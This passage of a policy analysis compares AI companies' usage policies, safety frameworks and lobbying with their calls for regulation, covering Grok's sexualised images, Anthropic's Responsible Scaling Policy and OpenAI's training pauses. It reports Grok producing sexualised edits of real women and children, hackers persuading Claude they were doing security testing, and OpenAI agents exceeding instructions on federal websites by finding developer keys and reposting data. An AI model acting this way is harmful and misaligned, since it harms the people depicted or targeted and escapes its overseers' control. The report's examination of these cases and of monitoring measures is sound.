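### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI had no comparable privacy reason to hesitate. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owned, asked Grok to edit photographs of real women to make them look nearly undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

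xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company didn't need a reviewer to discover the problem, because the images were appearing on its own network. It answered reporters' questions with an automatic message accusing the traditional media of lying. X then warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

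That warning shifted responsibility to users as if Grok were a neutral tool, although xAI had built the image editor and could change what it produced.

On January 9, X imposed its first limit, restricting image generation in public posts to paying subscribers. This made offenders easier to identify but also made it a paid feature, and Grok's separate app remained available. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and that it would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. Reporters who tested Grok over the following weeks could still sometimes get the images.

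Between those dates, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general opened another. The European Commission began formal proceedings on January 26. X's second, stricter limit therefore came after governments had acted, although public outcry alone might have led to it.

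Elon Musk, who runs xAI, accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. In 2024 he had supported California's SB 1047, but that bill dealt with catastrophic risks and would not have covered sexual images made with xAI's image editor. His support for it therefore could not have replaced the company's own rules on such images. At most, it may have given him a reputation for caring about AI safety that was unwarranted, given how the image editor worked.

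### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic began publishing reports on misuse of Claude before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in September and banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days. It said it also told the affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and improved its detection.

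In 2026 one AI developer disclosed that users had sought help with biological weapons, which its usage policy forbids. Such a disclosure is useful to legislators because it shows that people try this. It is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards work, because a developer can't count the requests that its filters and reviewers missed.

Amodei's testing proposal covered the same risk that year, but Anthropic's promise to keep its filters against such weapons doesn't depend on a law. If the company were using its call for regulation as a substitute for its own safeguards, it would more likely have made the filters conditional on a law.

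But Amodei's proposal covers which models a company may release, not when Anthropic must tell the police about someone who asks for a weapon. Anthropic keeps the same discretion over that decision that OpenAI had in June 2025, and a user looking for a pathogen may be at least as dangerous as one describing a shooting.

### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge | xAI and Grok's images | Anthropic, hacking and biological weapons |
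|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy already forbade | Using ChatGPT to threaten or plan violence | Pornographic images of real people; sexualising children | Malware and weapons design |
| What the company knew | Reviewers had read the first account almost eight months before the attack | The images were public on its own network | It found the hackers itself, and saw that users sought help with biological weapons |
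| What it said | The account fell short of its threshold; later, an apology | Users who made illegal images would face consequences | It published the misuse |
| What it changed, and when | Looser referral criteria, by its own account before the attack; better detection, police contacts and stricter answers promised after it | A limit to paying users on January 9; a block on undressing real people on January 14 | Bans within about ten days and better detection; a promise to keep its biological weapons filters |
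| Whether it asked for a law on the same risk | No, and it denied in court that it had a duty to warn | No | Yes, for testing models before release |
| Who can check | Courts and, if its order stands, a privacy commissioner | Anyone who tries Grok, and regulators | Mostly Anthropic, with evaluators it lets in |

Every company's usage policy already banned the misuse, so stricter wording would not have helped. OpenAI's failure came when a reviewer or manager had to decide whether to make a phone call. xAI released an image editor without filters that enforced its own rules. Counting the restrictions in developers' policies, as Klyman did, would not have revealed either weakness.

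How soon the companies came under pressure depended a lot on whether the public could see the misuse. The public could see Grok's images, and X imposed its stricter limit within about three weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the banned account until after eight people had died. The public also couldn't see what hackers had done with Anthropic's model, but the company chose to publish it. It deserves credit for that, although a report about catching attackers is easier to publish than one about letting a dangerous user go.

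Competition explains little of these companies' conduct. Referring a user to the police loses a company almost no customers, and OpenAI didn't argue otherwise in its letter to Ottawa. xAI might have lost some subscribers if it had blocked the images sooner, but it also lost access to two countries by waiting.

The critics' prediction about Larkfield's chief executive doesn't fit OpenAI well either. After the shooting, Altman apologised and did not blame legislators, and O'Leary said that the company had changed its own criteria. OpenAI accepted some of the blame and took on more of the duty to prevent harm, but contested legal liability. A company can do all of this without calling for regulation, so the absence of such a call did not mean that OpenAI was taking full responsibility.

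OpenAI's promises may also have weakened the case for a law. Solomon said in February that he would give the company a chance to describe its changes before ministers turned to legislation, and in late November Canada still had no binding AI law. Canadian ministers may have reacted to voluntary steps as officials did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But Canada had been slow to regulate AI before the shooting, so OpenAI's letter can explain only part of the delay.

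## How company policies and their enforcement changed

Canada's ministers gave OpenAI time partly because it had promised to improve its own rules. That decision is more likely to work out if companies keep such rules, and their record since 2024 is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each dropped a well-known restriction. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work without any law requiring it, while asking for laws that would slow everybody.

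| Date | Company | Change in its own rules or practice | Call for regulation by the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Ends its blanket ban on military use | Altman asks the Senate for regulation, 2023 |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls AI too important not to regulate, 2023 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gives up its general promise to pause | Recommends outside oversight of all leading developers in the same policy; asks for tests that could block releases, June 2026 |
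| August to November 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses training, holds back a model, adds reviews | Asks Congress for mandatory requirements, September 2026 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delays training its next model | Outlines legislation in the same essay |

### Military use and weapons

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses in its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. A year later, Google deleted its promise not to pursue certain applications, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win.

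Neither change looks like a company replacing its own rule with a call for regulation. Altman had asked for licences for the most powerful models and Pichai had called for regulation of AI in general, and neither proposal would have set rules for how armies use AI. OpenAI did later leave military limits largely to the law when it accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use clause, but it relied on existing laws.

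The change went well beyond those two companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. "Boy oh boy has that changed," said Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute.

### Anthropic's promises before 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a harder case because Anthropic loosened it on the same risks it wanted governments to regulate. The first version came out in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. That version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards weren't ready.

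Williams and Freund trace how the promise's escape clause changed. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

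For 16 months, Anthropic had a written plan to loosen its safeguards and call for regulation at the same time, depending on how a rival behaved. Announcing this in advance was more honest than doing it quietly, as critics suspect companies of doing. But most readers seem to have thought Anthropic's promise to pause was firm, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct that impression.

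The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists smaller steps back. In October 2024 the company raised the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its current security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for instance, that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.

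Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that other companies were cutting corners too. It cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its main model. These changes are hard to see as companies replacing their own rules with regulation, because the companies gave up some of those rules while asking for fairly little law, and Amodei was still advising legislators in 2024 not to be too prescriptive.

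### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In July, after four smaller revisions, the two lists looked like this:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Industry-wide recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
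| A model could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, strong enough to cover well-funded attackers |
| A model trusted with sensitive systems could sabotage them | Publish what it knows about the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that sabotage won't raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
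| Models could automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research into better security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and a report that outsiders review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The promise in the first row is the firmest. Anthropic commits to using classifiers at least as robust as the ones it first used for this purpose, continuing to reward people who find ways around them, and checking the trusted users it exempts. It also expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide standard for that danger. Williams and Freund stress that the new version did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards.

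The promises Anthropic weakened were about the future. It moved protection against theft by governments (the think tank RAND's Security Level 4) to the right-hand column. It had also promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks. The new version dropped both that threshold and the promise.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals do more, or if it has a clear lead.

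Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly with the collective action argument. But it wrote that the situation it feared, having to stop while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It therefore loosened a promise before competition had made the promise too hard to keep.

Anthropic also gave a reason for the change that was unrelated to its rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Such consequences give a company a reason to run weak tests or interpret the results leniently, so a strict promise can make its risk assessments less reliable. This argument seems right, but Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

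### What remains of the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It has replaced that language with an appendix that lists two situations in which it promises to delay.

Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it will delay until its own are as good. If only some competitors have strong safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

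Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic has redefined more than once. In the current version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably in part because of AI's own contribution. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI dramatically speeds up progress but something else slows it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic made the clarification because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but the clarification makes the promise to delay harder to trigger.

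ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that by November METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI itself. Anthropic's threshold uses a different measure, which covers progress in general and compares it with a period before AI contributed much. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported second-hand, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before it sold shares to the public. The text of the policy did not change, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2.

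Williams and Freund regretted the loss of the old promise to pause because a pause would have warned the public and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would get much less attention. But they were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

### What Anthropic added

In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must also say when it thinks a model is dangerous, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are no safer, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

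In that situation, Anthropic must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This revises the old escape clause, which also paired lobbying with a decision to accept more risk. The company now has to report on its lobbying, so a reader could object that it did too little.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but does not promise to reach. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the whole policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The plan can still be worth something if Anthropic carries it out, and there are early signs that it does. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding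 ways past its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, a comparison Anthropic made itself.

Some later revisions changed who can scrutinize Anthropic's Risk Reports. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

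### Did the call for regulation replace the promise?

Anthropic changed its own rule on the same risks that its later calls for regulation cover. It writes in the policy that the best way to put the industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, possibly under national regulation. On theft by foreign governments and on pausing, Anthropic is therefore waiting for a law or for its rivals before taking a step it had once promised, which is replacement under the four tests. On chemical and biological weapons, its call for regulation complements its own policy, because it kept its filters and also asked for government testing.

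The argument that competition keeps a company from acting alone is strongest for the very expensive steps Anthropic moved to the right-hand column. Karnofsky says that some of the highest security standards aren't currently possible at all. But the column also contains cheaper steps. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers with models able to automate AI research adopt an internal usage policy, with controls that stop even the chief executive from getting around it. Customers wouldn't notice such a policy, and Anthropic may well have similar rules already, so it could promise them without waiting for anyone else.

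The order of events counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. A call for regulation meant to excuse it from its promises would most naturally have come in February, when it announced the rewrite. Its strong call came in June, after Williams and Freund complained in March that its advocacy lagged behind its own argument. Tegmark sees the delay as the real failure. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

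His argument is plausible for Anthropic. In 2023 the company had a written promise to pause and feared that rivals might undercut it. A company in that position should want a legislature to impose the same promise on everyone. Amodei replies that nobody then knew enough about the dangers to write a good law. If so, Anthropic also knew too little to promise a detailed list of future safeguards, as it now more or less concedes.

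### The missing threshold for hacking

Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as an ability it was still assessing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to believe that such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Four months later, Amodei included cyberattacks among the four risks for government testing. Anthropic revised its framework again in July, but none of the framework's four danger thresholds concerns hacking.

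Anthropic wants the government to test models for dangerous hacking ability, but its own safety framework has no threshold for it. OpenAI's framework has one. Anthropic's usage policy bans malware, but it doesn't address whether to train or release a model that is too good at hacking. Competition is a poor reason for leaving out a threshold, because writing one would take very little effort compared with the safeguards it might trigger.

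### One document for the law and another for everything else

State laws now require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which should make loosening those frameworks riskier. But Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't meant to cover every regulation. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the document it wrote in May for California and the European Union.

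Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the ones they file with regulators. The two can define a catastrophe differently, and a company may experiment more freely in a document that regulators don't enforce. But the separation also makes voluntary promises easier to loosen, because editing them may have no legal consequences. Suppose Larkfield promises 100 reviewers in its voluntary framework and 40 in the one it files with the state. If it cuts its reviewers to 50, it breaks the voluntary promise but probably no law. Legislators who rely on companies to keep their own promises need to check which document the law covers.

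### Changes to usage policies

Companies have mostly added to their usage policies, and the changes have had little connection to what they asked of governments. In August 2025 Anthropic added explicit bans on breaking into computer systems and on helping to make powerful explosives. The same revision relaxed a broad ban on political content, which now mainly covers deceptive or disruptive uses. In 2026 Anthropic added the ban on cruelty towards its models, which no American law requires. OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's answers about mass attacks that October, also without a law requiring it.

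These additions are easy to make, partly because few customers object to a ban on explosives.

### OpenAI's pauses

Promises to pause were once fairly common, and METR treated them as a standard element of safety frameworks in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped theirs, according to reviewers whose work Axios described. OpenAI nevertheless paused afterward.

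On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face hack and the possibility that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but only before release for a "High" model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated that first halt to July.

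OpenAI halted training again in late September, around the time it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Training restarted on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

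During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A company that relied on its call for regulation would have had little reason to give up sales of the model.

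On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI began writing its own framework without waiting for a legislature to act.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out checks for three stages (research, use by its own staff, and public release), with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Models now train without internet access. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, training stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

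OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in the same month as the second pause. Both concerned the same kind of risk, so the request complemented the company's own practice. The request probably didn't cause the change in practice, since the incidents explain both. Public pressure was also strong. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

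No law was close, however. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI paused in September even though it had an unusually good opportunity to excuse itself by pointing to government inaction.

A pause made under pressure still binds a company less than a rule would. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards that its internal safety group recommends, although a board committee oversees such decisions. Around December 1, the company proposed shared safety checks for all developers, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI could show that it is serious about the proposal by publishing a threshold for its own models now.

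### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. ABC News reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

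Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to safety projects such as alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

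In the same essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. He describes Anthropic's own steps as a first move towards following that outline voluntarily. No company has claimed more directly that its own actions complement its call for regulation. Anthropic's steps also meet the hardest of the four tests, because it slowed down without waiting for other companies, which is the step companies have the best excuse for not taking.

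At the doubled pace METR measured, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did the previous year, so the delay sets Anthropic back more than it would have in 2025. But even if the company lost all six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of a year at that pace would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old one. It will lose less than six weeks, because it has delayed only one stage of one model's training.

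Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after their debut. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

Anthropic chose to delay, and its written policy probably would not have required it to. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the steps over time. If Anthropic adds the higher standard to its Responsible Scaling Policy, any later managers who drop it will have to say so publicly. For now, outsiders know that there is a higher standard but can't check whether the model that starts training in January has met it.

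### What outsiders can see of enforcement

Outsiders learn of a training pause from the company's announcement, but they have much less information about how well a company enforces its usage policy, because enforcement happens privately, account by account.

In October 2023 a group led by Stanford researchers scored ten developers on an index of 100 questions about what they disclosed, including how they enforced their usage policies. Meta scored highest, at 54, and the average was 37. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by describing a review process that works badly.

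In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents, research and the institute's survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. All nine companies did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

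The grades are limited evidence for two reasons. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, so their standards are high. The companies' silence may also have hurt them, since the three that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. This is a reasonable criticism of the grading, but it also confirms that Mistral cannot enforce a usage policy on copies of its models that others run.

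Testers can check one part of enforcement by asking a chatbot for something its maker forbids. In a Center for Countering Digital Hate study published in 2026, researchers posed as teenage boys planning violent attacks and questioned ten popular chatbots. Eight usually gave some help. Claude tried most reliably to talk the user out of the attack. Tests like this show how a chatbot answers users, but not whether software flagged the testers' accounts, whether a reviewer read the conversations, or whether anyone considered calling the police.

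OpenAI's failure before the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened at that later stage, which companies could let outsiders test. Suppose Larkfield lets an independent group open 120 accounts without telling the reviewers. Sixty contain conversations that meet Larkfield's written criteria for a police referral, and sixty contain scenes from violent novels. One manager knows which accounts are part of the test and stops any referral of them before it reaches the police.

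| | Accounts that should lead to a referral | Novelists |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by the testers | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged by software | 48 | 30 |
| Referred by reviewers | 36 | 3 |

The software missed 12 accounts, and reviewers let another 12 go after reading them, so Larkfield would learn that better software alone could fix only half the problem. The public would also learn how often the company would have reported a novelist, which matters to people worried about privacy.

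The testers' conversations would never look exactly like real ones, and Larkfield might warn its staff to be careful that month, so the group would have to repeat the test at times it chose. Even so, the tests would cost little, no customers would leave, and no law would have to change.

The outside checks that Anthropic has accepted would not show whether a reviewer had wrongly closed a case. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed the main procedures in its safety framework, but not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. METR's access let it measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

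## What companies asked lawmakers for

Outsiders can check a company's lobbying more easily than its enforcement of its own usage policies, because American law requires companies to disclose some of their lobbying. Lobbying also helps show how seriously to take a company's calls for regulation. A company that goes on television to ask for strict rules, then works against them in committee, gets credit for the request without taking on any duty.

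### How to read a lobbying disclosure

A company that employs federal lobbyists must file a report every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The report gives the total spent, the names of the lobbyists, the issues they raised (often with bill numbers), and the parts of government they contacted. It does not break down spending by issue or give the company's position on any of them. One filing for Anthropic lists matters related to the reliability of AI, infrastructure and national security, which is too broad to show what the company requested.

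If a bill says that chatbot companies "shall" report credible threats to the police, a company's lobbyist might persuade a senator's staff to change the word to "may" while a victims' group lobbies to keep "shall". Both would list the same bill number in their lobbying disclosures. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that he had repeatedly seen Big Tech's lobbyists change "shall" to "may" at the last minute. Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, warned that company leaders may want regulation but "often do not want that regulation".

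Evidence of what a company asked for comes from news reports and from its letters to legislators, testimony and replies to public consultations. Consultation replies are useful because the company writes them itself and agencies usually publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than governments, universities and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. Businesses' replies are therefore better evidence of what they want than of whether they are right.

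Trade groups make it harder to tell what a company has asked lawmakers for, because the company can stay silent on a bill, or praise its aims, while an association it funds opposes the bill.

Occasionally a company's position can be inferred from the lobbying topic alone. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbying covered Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026* (2026). Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it was presumably lobbying to keep its own usage policy, not asking the government to take over setting such limits.

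### The latest totals

The second quarter of 2026 is the latest for which all five companies' totals can be compared. These are the amounts they spent on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars:

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 4.1 (Alphabet, its parent) | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | nearly 2 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

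The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the other three come from the advocacy group Tech Oversight. Alphabet's first-quarter figure of 4.1 probably includes more than Google's own filing. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, put Google at about 6.5 for the half-year, which would leave only about 2.9 for the first quarter.

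OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about a fifth of the five companies' second-quarter spending, and Meta spent nearly twice as much as the two combined. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing much faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million that quarter, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but by the count in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, the three spent at most about $5.1 million. POGO's figure therefore isn't comparable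 with those in the table. Double counting may explain the gap, since outside lobbying firms file their own reports on money that a company's total may already include.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The spending totals can't support that claim because they don't show which side the money was on, and Anthropic's other spending contradicts it.

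### Altman in Washington and OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023, Altman told the Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper about the EU's draft AI Act, which would place heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its best-known model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself.

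Eight days after the hearing, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too strict. Altman dropped the threat within days. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the report in arguing that companies use the race with China to resist oversight.

The two requests are compatible in principle. Altman wanted licences for models above some level of ability, and OpenAI objected to treating a model as dangerous merely because people could use it for many things. But in both places OpenAI favoured a threshold that the products it was then selling did not meet. Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobbied against the Act's rules for general-purpose models, as did the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which won over the French and German governments. Anthropic is not known to have done so.

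The final EU AI Act kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category but gave their developers separate duties. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that spells out those duties, and Meta refused. OpenAI therefore accepted milder rules than those it had first resisted.

### Bills in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, and came a year after the chief executives called for rules. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress rather than the states should regulate such risks. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta registered "Concerns". Trade groups representing the big AI companies also opposed it.

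Anthropic registered its position on the bill as "Support If Amended". After the legislature changed the bill, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Supporters treated the letter as an endorsement, although it was not quite one. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, was the only head of a major developer to back the bill plainly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

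SB 53, the safety-framework law that Newsom signed a year later, required much less, and Anthropic supported it before it passed. OpenAI opposed it and urged the governor to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. After the legislature passed it, Meta said the bill had room for improvement but was a step in the right direction.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In 2025 trade groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised an early version. Negotiations then brought the bill closer to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

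In 2026 Illinois went further with SB 315, which added a yearly outside audit to the duty to publish. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had earlier treated state laws as an obstacle to a national standard, but by then it saw laws like SB 315 as a way to get one, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism."

OpenAI seems to have warmed to state laws as they became more alike and as its own practices came to match them. Supporting laws under those conditions commits a company to less than supporting a demanding bill does. The same could be said of Anthropic's support for SB 53, since Anthropic already published a safety framework. SB 1047 was a harder test of companies' support for regulation, and none of the five companies in the lobbying table clearly supported it.

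### The request to override state laws

In March 2025 the companies answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Their replies are the best record of what they wanted from the federal government when they thought it was on their side.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary framework to replace state laws. Participating developers would let officials test new models and in return would get government contracts and warnings of security threats, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). Meyer pointed out that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago". Leading developers, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration such testing.

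Google also wanted pre-emption, but would accept federal rules on particular uses of AI if they did not hold developers responsible for misuse of their tools. No other reply came as close to an open request to shift responsibility. Under such a law, Google's usage policy would still ban the misuse, but someone else would bear the legal blame if Google failed to enforce it.

Both companies cited China. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Abiri quotes the phrase as an example of using the race with China to argue against oversight.

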